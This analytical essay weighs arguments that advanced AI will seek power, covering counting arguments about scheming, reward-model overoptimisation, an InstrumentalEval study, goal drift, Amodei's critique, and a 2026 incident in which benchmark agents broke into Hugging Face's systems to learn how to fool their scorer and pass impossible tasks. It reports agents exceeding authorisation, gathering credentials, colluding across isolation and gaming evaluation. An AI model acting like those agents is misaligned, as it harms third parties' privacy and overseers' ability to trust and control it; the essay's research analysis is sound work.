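The commenter who argued with Ngo about the strawberry also defended the older arguments by explaining which beliefs they were meant to counter. Otherwise thoughtful people used to believe that a smarter AI would automatically work out what was right and do it. Others thought that an AI wouldn't hurt anyone unless it hated people or somebody had programmed it to kill. According to another commenter in the same discussion, Yudkowsky once held the first belief and therefore dismissed the need for research on the problem. Someone who holds either belief learns a lot from hearing that most possible minds would lead to disaster.

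The commenter compared this to a game played with a crudely carved die with many sides and unfamiliar symbols. The players say the die is loaded. At first you assume that something bad happens if one particular symbol comes up. Then the players explain that something bad happens *unless* one particular symbol comes up. You should now expect a bad result, even though you know the symbols aren't equally likely.

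If the die has 20 sides and you have no idea which way it is loaded, your probability of a bad result should rise from 5% when one side is bad to 95% when 19 are. The commenter is right about this, so a count of possibilities can be informative even when they are not equally likely. But the comparison assumes that you have no reason to expect one side more than another. If you learned that the person who carved the die was trying to make the one safe symbol come up, you would no longer say 95%, and your estimate would depend on how good they were at carving dice.

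Ngo had made roughly this reply, using Garfinkel's example of a steering wheel. The commenter answered that this was why the die was loaded, since rolling a loaded die also picks out a small part of what is possible. However, unlike with the players of the game, we know which way developers are trying to load the die.

A second comparison has the same strength and weakness. You can be very confident that a map of the most distant Earth-sized planet in the Milky Way doesn't look like a map of the Earth, because there are so many other ways for a planet to look. You can be confident of this even though a planet's geography isn't chosen by a random draw and the only such planet you have seen up close is the Earth. The commenter thought the debate about AI had been similar, if less extreme, and concluded that the burden of proof falls on whoever says that AI will be fine by default.

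A distant planet's coastlines are unlikely to match the shape of Africa, because nothing pushes them towards it. If engineers had spent years remodelling the planet from a map of the Earth, we couldn't be confident that there was no match without knowing how far they had got. They might have made a good copy, or one that matched only in the places they had photographed. AI developers are in a position more like that of the engineers. They try to shape a system towards human values, so the rarity of those values among possible minds isn't enough to predict whether the system will have them.

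Ngo also disagreed about the burden of proof. He thought our experience of technology, in which "we build things that do what we want", was a better starting point for someone who knew little about AI. The commenter replied that one could just as well start from the arrival of a new invasive species, or from the unintended side effects of new technologies, which are common even when the technology does its job, as a paperclip machine would by making paperclips.

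Neither of them can win the argument by choosing a comparison, because each comparison is a rough guess about $r$ from a different set of past cases, and AI resembles each set in some ways. The side effects seem the most useful of the three because they are failures of things people designed. They are also evidence that such failures are usually limited and that people often correct them.

Ngo and the commenter ended up closer in their views than their comparisons suggest. The commenter thought there was about an even chance that the early arguments had changed people's minds too much. Ngo agreed that the arguments should have made people more worried, but not as worried as Yudkowsky, who thinks the default path gives us almost no chance of success. If Ngo's charge of circularity is right, it is a problem for step 5. The comparisons with the die and the planet would not support step 6 even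 if safe goals were as rare as the commenter believed.

### Does training find whatever is most common?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) argued for a stronger conclusion in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They criticised an argument that Carlsmith had examined in a report on *scheming*, in which an AI seeks power while deceiving people into thinking that it shares their aims. According to this argument, a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still do well in training, because behaving well during training would serve that goal. A system that does well without scheming needs a much more specific goal. There are therefore more possible schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

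Belrose and Pope reply with a parody of the reasoning about schemers. Developers train a neural network by gradually adjusting its *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it answers a set of examples well. Many possible networks would answer all the examples correctly but give nonsense answers to everything else, a failure researchers call *overfitting*. These far outnumber the networks that have learned the real pattern, so by the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce an overfitted network.

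One of their examples is a network that other researchers trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using 992 sums. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible answers. A function picked at random from all those that get the 992 sums right would have only a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any particular other sum right. Yet networks trained like this learn to get new sums right.

Some networks are nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than guesswork on new ones. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found some by deliberately rewarding a network for failing on examples outside its training set. Ordinary training passes close to such networks, but on the same task it arrived at one with 98.5% accuracy on new examples.

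Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for dice only because manufacturers make them to land on each side equally often. If you applied it to every angle at which a die could come to rest, you would expect dice to balance on their corners regularly.

They also doubt that a trained system has a goal in the sense the argument needs, which is a separate component that could have held any of thousands of other goals. On their view, a goal is a convenient description of how a system behaves. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation and picks the one that a second program rates as least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The system could consider vastly more plans without finding one that involved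 blackmailing the hospital's administrator. It would probably pick a plan that exploited a quirk in the second program, such as having the staff clean the operating theatre for ever and never operate.

This is a good reason not to expect every system with a search inside it to scheme. But a hospital that never operates is also a fair example of steps 2 and 3. The rating covers lawsuits but omits the patient's health, and a thorough enough search pushes the patient's health to an extreme.

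Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming appearing spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less".

### Replies to the parody

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that the parody counts functions when it should count settings of the weights, because training picks weights. Many settings can produce the same function, and simple functions have more settings than complicated ones. Suppose one simple function that gets new sums right has 1,000 settings, and 99 complicated functions that get them wrong have one each. A function picked at random would be wrong 99% of the time, but a setting picked at random would be right 91% of the time. Counting settings can therefore support the prediction that networks will learn real patterns.

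If this correction is right, the next question is whether training's preference for simple functions also favours honest systems over schemers. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, thinks it doesn't, because it takes more information to specify the goal of being helpful than to leave the goal to chance. He also points out that an overfitted network fails as soon as it is given new examples, whereas a capable schemer would keep giving the right answers for as long as it expected people to be checking.

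Byrnes concedes that deception takes more computation than honesty, which is some evidence against it, though perhaps a tiny amount. He also concedes that if we have other reasons to think a system can't scheme, we learn almost nothing by counting its possible goals. His argument is about systems already capable of long-term deception.

A reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay asked what counting possibilities contributes once we weight them by probability. Most lottery tickets lose, and every ticket has the same chance, so yours will probably lose. Almost every guess about how a bent coin is biased is also wrong, but if the coin has come up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, you can be confident that its chance of heads is close to 0.6. The number of wrong guesses no longer matters, because the tosses have made nearly all of them extremely improbable.

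Carlsmith never claimed much for the strict version of the argument. He prefers a hazier one, that since a system could end up scheming in many ways, we should take the possibility seriously until we learn more. His reply imagines that Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If that is all you know, it would be strange to feel confident that Bob didn't eat Chinese food. If you then learn that Bob played golf last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, you know that counting venues would have misled you about that afternoon, but you have learned very little about his taste in food.

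Learning that Bob had sought out Mexican restaurants in another city full of Chinese ones would be evidence about what he will eat for dinner. Carlsmith says the facts about overfitting could be similar evidence about whether training produces schemers, but only if we know what training selects for and whether schemers have less of it. He would rather see work on those questions than on the principle of indifference.

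Belrose and Pope are clearly right that a large number of bad possibilities doesn't by itself make a bad result likely. In their addition example, $r$ is astronomically large because the feedback separates good networks from bad ones, or because simplicity happens to do so. We can't assume the same for schemers without showing that feedback or simplicity also separates them from good networks. The essay offers some evidence of this kind. For example, networks prefer functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that nobody was watching.

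That evidence seems too thin to support a 0.1% probability of scheming. If 99% of the candidates were schemers, training would have to favour each non-schemer over each schemer by a factor of about 99,000 to make the probability that low. Belrose and Pope wouldn't start from 99%, because they reject setting the odds by counting candidates. Their objection removes one reason to think scheming is likely, but it doesn't show that scheming is very unlikely.

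### What to count

Another problem with the formula for the chance of harm is that somebody has to decide what counts as one design. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with a puzzle from the nineteenth-century mathematician Joseph Bertrand. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. Someone randomly draws a *chord*, a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

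You could draw the chord by choosing its two endpoints at random. If you turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first endpoint, the chord is longer than a side when the second endpoint falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3. You could instead choose a random point on a random radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point is in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2. Or you could choose the chord's midpoint at random from the area inside the circle. The chord is longer than a side if its midpoint falls within a circle with the same centre and half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

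All three methods treat every possibility alike, and they disagree because they count different things. There is no right answer until someone says how they will draw the chord. We could likewise count minds by goals, by programs or by settings of a network's weights, and the share of harmful ones might differ each time.

This affects $r$ as well. Suppose that developers would produce a harmful AI half the time. If harmful designs make up 99% of one list and half of another, $r$ is 99 on the first list and 1 on the second. The probability that developers produce a harmful AI is the same in both cases, but the first list makes them seem to be preventing an almost inevitable outcome, while the second makes them seem to have no effect. The 99% therefore has no fixed meaning without a description of the designs and a process that chooses among them.

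One commenter replied that the choice of list hardly matters. The commenter's example was a list of every possible setting of the weights in an enormous neural network. Some settings would give a superintelligent machine, but only a vanishingly small share of those machines would be friendly. Making friendly ones common would require putting a great deal of very specific information into how much each setting counts. The commenter thought the same would be true of nearly any other list.

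The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. But it may well be true, and if so it is useful, because it means safety has to come from information that people supply. Training supplies a lot of information, but safety depends on whether it is the right information. Marklund and colleagues tried to calculate something similar for written objectives.

The commenter also seems to accept that the count is only a beginning. In the commenter's made-up example, the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly is less than one in $10^{9999}$, but it rises to around 20% if the network started by learning from human text, and perhaps to 50% after further training. The commenter said that almost all of the work is in finding out how the details of training change the odds. The author granted that counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further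 they are from how people really train these systems.

The author and the commenter disagreed about whether to assign probabilities at all. The author was reluctant to because we know so little about the process. The commenter asked the author to imagine a bet that paid a billion dollars if a superintelligent AI left people alive and cost one cent if it didn't. Anyone who would take the bet must think that survival has some minimum probability. The bet shows that we can't avoid having rough probabilities if we have to act, but it doesn't make the ones we get by counting any better.

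### Which goals selection favours

Gyges points out in *Counting Arguments and AI* that counting arguments are also popular with creationists. A creationist might calculate that there are about $10^{130}$ possible chains of 100 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Hardly any do anything useful, so the creationist concludes that the useful ones could never have arisen by chance. The mistake is to assume that proteins form whole and at random, when evolution keeps small improvements and builds on them.

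The post on Bertrand's puzzle has a similar example. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny share would produce one with legs. Most would produce some kind of blob with a brain. Yet mice, dogs and people all have legs, because legs were useful where intelligent animals evolved. The post concludes only that we don't know how hard it would be to set up a process that makes not killing people as common as having legs.

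Evolution, however, favours legs because they are useful to the animal that has them. It has no comparable tendency to make an animal safe for other species, unless the animal's own survival depends on those species. If we want to use evolution as a guide, we have to ask what an AI system's success would depend on, and whether it would continue to depend on people.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) tries to answer this question for systems that improve themselves and compete with one another. It accepts that almost any goal is possible, but argues that competition would favour agents whose goals lead directly to more intelligence, more options and a better understanding of the world. It argues that these agents would eventually crowd out both paperclip maximisers and agents with human morality. The post says this would not guarantee a future compatible with human beings.

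Suppose two agents could each double their resources every year. One reinvests everything, and the other uses a tenth of its resources to make paperclips at the end of each year. After 50 years the first is nearly 200 times as large as the second, so competition does work against an agent that regularly diverts resources to its final goal. But a patient paperclip maximiser would also reinvest everything and make its paperclips after the competition was over. Until then it would behave just like its rival, so selection could not favour either one. This is a problem for the claim that one goal would win, but it doesn't make anyone else in the competition safer, since both agents would want the same land and energy.

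Developers select differently, more like farmers who breed from their calmest bulls. They keep the systems that do what customers want and retrain or discard the rest. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also worked at MIRI, think this will fail if developers keep using methods like today's. They think such methods produce machines with preferences very unlike ours, partly because a system can do well in training in many ways. They compare training to natural selection, which made humans good at having children without making us want as many as possible. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that this is an extended metaphor, with no clear premises and no theory that data could refute.

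The comparison shows that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce creatures that want another. It doesn't show how often this happens, or how far a system's goals would differ from what it was selected for if its developers could inspect its behaviour, change the feedback and start again. A farmer can breed calm cattle within a few generations because a bad-tempered bull is easy to recognise and can't pretend to be calm. Whether developers can do as well depends on whether the systems they would want to reject reveal their faults before release, and on whether commercial rivals will wait while they check.

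## What trained systems have shown so far

Researchers can check parts of the argument against existing systems. They need separate evidence on whether optimising a proxy damages the variables it omits, whether systems pursue convergent instrumental goals, and whether they maximise without limit. For example, a chatbot optimised for a poor measure of quality might get worse at answering questions without seeking any power, and a program might steal a password to finish a task, then stop because it had finished.

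### Optimising a learned reward

The best-measured example of a harmful proxy is the *reward model*, a program that developers use to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which answer people will prefer. Developers then optimise the chatbot for the reward model's score, which is much cheaper than asking a person to judge every answer.

Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this can go before the answers get worse. Because the experiment needed too many comparisons for human judges, they used a "gold-standard" reward model instead and treated its preferences as the truth. They trained proxy reward models on its judgements, then optimised against them with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot itself, and with best-of-*n* sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of *n*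 answers without changing the chatbot. With either method, too much optimisation could raise the proxy score while lowering the gold score.

The amount of optimisation is measurable as a *KL divergence*, which is zero when the optimised chatbot gives every answer with the same probability as the original, and grows as the two come apart. If $d$ is the square root of this divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning roughly follows

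$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the proxy reward model and the amount of data behind it. The score is zero at the start by definition. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, and the score is back to zero at $\ln d = \alpha/\beta$. The second point is always about 7.4 times as far from the original chatbot as the first, measured by KL divergence. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 1/3, for example, the gold score peaks at about 2.5 when the divergence is 55, drops to about 1.7 by 200, and reaches zero at about 403. The formula predicts negative scores after that, but a fitted curve is a poor guide outside the range that researchers measured.

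Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well as the formula, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact shape. In the same study, correcting for the length of answers, a simple feature that weaker models tend to exaggerate, didn't solve the problem and might have made it worse. Ruling out the explosion in Yudkowsky's story similarly changed only how the Outcome Pump caused harm.

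More data might postpone the decline, but it is hard to say by how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons without finding an explicit law for its effect.

These experiments support steps 2 and 3 in a mild form. The gold score rose and then fell, as did the true value of the company's land, which improved until the factory took half of it. But the gold score fell because optimisation found answers that the reward model overrated, which is an example of Goodhart's law rather than competition for a limited resource. Nobody's survival depended on the quality of the answers, and a developer with an independent measure of quality could have stopped optimising at the peak.

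### Instrumental goals during training

Reinforcement learning optimises a model's behaviour against an objective, so it is a natural place to look for convergent instrumental goals. He et al. (2025) created a benchmark, InstrumentalEval, to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue these goals. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the benchmark to follow a single model through its training.

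InstrumentalEval tests a language model on 76 tasks in six categories, such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself and strategically appearing aligned. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.5 count as instrumental. Alparslan and colleagues tested OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers have released versions from many points in its training. The developers first trained it to imitate example answers, then to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with an automatic checker that rewards correct solutions to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding.

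| Point in training | Instrumental answers (of 76) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 19 | 25.0% |
| After learning preferences | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise, then a fall. Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning started, and the peak at step 200 may be partly noise, since the count moved between 26 and 35 from step 50 to step 450 with no clear trend. The fall is more convincing, because between the first row and the last, 13 tasks stopped getting an instrumental answer and 3 started to. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time.

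A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family gave 27 instrumental answers after imitation and 17 at the end. Both counts were higher than the 7-billion-parameter model's, as you would expect if more capable models are more inclined to seek power, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The judging was not very reliable. A second judge agreed with the first on 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at step 200. Two judges that each picked out 46% of the answers at random would have agreed about half the time. The cap of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) on each answer could also have affected the trend. Reinforcement learning often teaches a model to reason at greater length, so more answers may have been cut off before they reached a plan, leaving less for the judge to object to.

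Some of the tasks also invite the behaviour they are meant to detect. One asks the model how it would handle climate sceptics at a conference, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". A model that lists such steps may only be following instructions. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a similar criticism by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who thought conflicting instructions might have caused behaviour that earlier looked like self-preservation. It proposes looking for logical inconsistencies instead. For example, a model might recommend replacing an old system with a slightly better one, but recommend against it when the model itself is the old system. Conflicting instructions would be a less likely explanation for this, because the two cases differ only in whether the model is the system being replaced.

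The OLMo results are evidence against the prediction that any reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to seek power. They are much weaker evidence about Ngo's prediction, which concerns training in environments where resources and power help. A mathematics checker does not reward a model for acquiring extra computers or staying switched on. Alparslan and colleagues note that the final model might have kept the same tendencies but become less likely to express them. They warn against using their result as evidence that models trained this way are broadly safe.

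### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents running on its models, using a benchmark called ExploitGym, when the agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days to study what the agents did and why. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

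Each agent was trying to pass a task. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended method, and agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to pass. They had already worked out the answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them, so they tried to learn how it worked in order to fool it. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

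In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for answers to the benchmark in Hugging Face's datasets. METR's later account puts more weight on the scorer. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, the reasons given included information about the scorer or access to it (97 agents), solutions or records of earlier attempts (89), wider access or credentials (66), and helping other agents (21). The main reason seemed to be the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions for about 30. An AI system classified the reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check its classifications closely.

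Hugging Face and its users bore much of the harm, since the agents reached private database records and private repositories. OpenAI was harmed too, because it wanted an honest measurement and the agents compromised parts of its research systems. Many agents recognised that they were going beyond their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Another continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. METR found that ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One agent refused to take part, and another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but carried on with the intrusion. A few considered alerting a human, but METR found none that did.

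This is better evidence for steps 2 and 3 outside the laboratory than the reward-model experiments are. The agents seemed to be aiming to pass, and they gave little weight to other people's privacy once an intrusion looked useful. Their objective was also bounded, since they could do no better than pass. But a bounded objective gives little protection against risky actions when an agent expects to score nothing by obeying the rules. If a pass is worth 1 and the permitted route is hopeless, an intrusion with a 5% chance of leading to a pass is worth 0.05, so the agent will choose it unless it also assigns a penalty to the intrusion itself.

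The incident is also some evidence for instrumental convergence. Collecting credentials was not part of the agents' assignment, but many collected them because they might be useful. Often the agents had no clear account of how the attack would help and hoped to find something interesting. One leading agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software it had to attack. When the agents it had sent to check found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, as you would expect if it wanted access only as a means of attacking that software. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of time.

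The evidence fits the prediction about survival less well. Several agents crashed or ended their own runs in experiments that could only help others. Many of them thought they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had little to lose. One with a very large remaining budget hesitated when others urged it to sacrifice itself, then agreed, reasoning that its own prospects were probably near zero. Omohundro would expect a chess robot to accept being scrapped if a copy carried on with the same goal, but many of these agents were helping others with different tasks. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain these sacrifices. METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

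OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and says they were operating under reduced safeguards. Most of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. CyberScoop reports that, by OpenAI's account, the behaviour behind the breach had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. This is a reason to lower $r$ somewhat in the calculation about how strongly development favours benign designs, because early feedback is supposed to let developers correct faults before they become serious, but it doesn't show whether $r$ is above or below 1.

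The seven hundred agents also can't be treated as independent tests, because about 95% of those involved were copies of that one model, nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they influenced one another. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the incident about step 5, which concerns most possible objectives. On step 4, the agents disregarded other people's interests, but METR's investigation didn't cover whether they would have done something much more harmful. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the records.

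### Signs of limitless maximising

An agent that breaks into a company to pass a test may have no further goal once it has passed. The evidence about maximising without limit comes mainly from simpler tasks. Pihlakas and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can drift into maximising one quantity in tasks that call for balance.

Such a drift has at least two possible explanations. Suppose a model has to keep a water tank half full, starts well, and then goes on adding water. It might be trying to maximise the amount of water, in which case it would look for a second tank when the first was full. Or it might be repeating its recent actions, as language models are prone to do, and would keep turning the same tap even after the tank overflowed. Only the first would be good evidence for step 1. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to block the usual action and see whether the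 model finds another way to add water.

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) put models in charge of simulated share trading with two objectives, making profits and reducing emissions. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both now old. Each model was assigned one objective as its goal and spent time pursuing the other as a means to it. The longer they did this, the further all of them drifted from their assigned goal, though some drifted much more than others. Models drifted both towards profits and towards lower emissions, and stating the goal more forcefully reduced the drift.

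These models did nearly the opposite of what Bostrom predicts for a coherent agent, which should protect its final goal from change. They seemed more like a person who takes a job to support writing a novel and ends up caring about the job. They were poor examples of single-minded maximisers, but a model that loses sight of a goal about emissions can still do damage.

People can also narrow a model's objective deliberately. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) observes that language models usually choose to protect life in obvious moral dilemmas, but argues that this doesn't show how they will act under a quota, a threat of decommissioning, or an order to treat one metric as the only objective. A model that sacrifices a wetland after such an order has accepted an incomplete objective from its user. That behaviour would be evidence about step 2 and a reason to be careful when giving orders, but it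 wouldn't show that training had given the model an unlimited goal of its own.

### Amodei's criticism

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* criticises the argument that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. In the version he describes, which is close to Ngo's, a model learns from many training environments that power helps with almost everything, then applies that lesson to the real world at people's expense. He thinks the argument's defenders mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof.

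He objects most to the hidden assumption that a model pursues "a single, coherent, narrow goal". He says Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex. A model picks up many humanlike motivations and *personas*, or characters, from the text it first learns from. Later training seems mostly to select among these personas instead of creating a new goal. It can also teach the model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out every step from the goal alone.

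Having several motives is not much protection by itself. When the company's program valued both factories and farmland, it still left no woodland. Learning a particular method for a task is a better safeguard, because a model with a settled way of writing software isn't choosing from every plan that would produce it. But the Hugging Face agents also knew which method they were supposed to use, and many abandoned it when they decided it couldn't work, so the safeguard may be weakest on tasks where the usual method fails.

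In other respects, the agents resemble Amodei's description more than Bostrom's pi-calculating AI. Some helped others at their own expense, and at least one carried on partly because its peers had. During an operation that broke into a company's servers, one agent vetoed a polite but unauthorised email to a researcher because it considered the email social engineering. A consistent maximiser would be unlikely to have such scruples unless they served its goal.

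Amodei is still worried, for reasons he considers more moderate and more robust. Models develop many strange behaviours, and he expects some of these to be persistent and focused, and some of those to be destructive. His worry doesn't depend on predicting how this will happen. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, conclude that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or seek power because it has a power-hungry personality rather than because power would help with its task. He rejects the idea that misalignment is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles", but thinks the risk is real and not trivial to address.

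This case for concern doesn't depend on steps 1 or 5, so most objections to those steps don't affect it. But it gives us little idea of how likely a disaster is, because "some fraction" of strange behaviours could mean a large fraction or a tiny one.

### Whether present systems are a fair test

One critic of Amodei replied that present systems aren't powerful enough to test the claim. The critic argued that models' rarely seeking power and their not being very dangerous are connected, because a system that never sought power in any form would be too weak for the work people most want done. On this view, even if somebody built a strong system without this tendency, somebody else could build a stronger one with it.

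A defender of Amodei answered with the example of a programming agent. It might understand that taking over the world would slightly improve its chances of finishing a program, yet keep writing code, because training shaped it to write code rather than to maximise the probability that the code exists. A person can likewise find no flaw in an argument for seizing power and still have no wish to do it. Such an agent seems possible. The example doesn't refute the point about a stronger rival, but that point depends on what people choose to build, so it doesn't show that the programming agent would start seeking power by itself.

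The critic is right that a weak system's good behaviour is limited evidence about a strong one. A comment on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a response to Amodei's essay, uses AI-2027, a fictional scenario about successive AI systems, to illustrate this difficulty. The second system is mostly aligned, the third is misaligned but not hostile, and the fourth is hostile. People in that world couldn't have found the evidence they needed until the third system existed.

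But if good behaviour from present systems is only weak evidence about a superintelligence, so is their bad behaviour. The Hugging Face agents carried out a complicated intrusion, and they are good evidence about agents of roughly that ability. However, anyone who uses them to predict how a superintelligence would behave needs a reason to expect the same motives to persist in more capable systems, just as Amodei would need a reason to expect personas to persist.

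Researchers could look for evidence favouring one view over the other before anyone builds a superintelligence. They could offer an agent extra credentials in two sets of tasks that differ only in whether the credentials help. An agent that reasons from its goal to the means would often take them when they help and hardly ever when they don't. An agent with a power-hungry persona would take them about equally often in both sets. METR's findings can't distinguish between these explanations, because nearly every agent it studied had some reason to think that access might help.

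Developers could also change the persona without changing the incentives, for example by removing stories about rebellious machines from the training text. If power-seeking disappeared and did not return on long, difficult tasks, that would support Amodei's account. If it returned whenever power was useful, or if agents found new ways to seek power after training had discouraged the old ones, the classic argument would look stronger.

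A third comparison would use models of increasing ability with otherwise similar training. Comparing the two sizes of OLMo is a very small start, since it covers only 76 tasks and uses written answers instead of actions. If power-seeking rose steadily with the ability to plan in several families of models, it would be hard to attribute to quirks of personality. If it stayed rare in agents that could run projects for months and had plenty of opportunities to seek power, the critic would have to explain how much more capable agents must be before the prediction applies.

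All of these comparisons could mislead if models behave differently when they recognise a test. Amodei himself notes that models show different personalities in different circumstances, so a problem might not appear until people rely on the system. Researchers would also need to watch agents during ordinary work, or learn to identify a model's aims from its internal workings.
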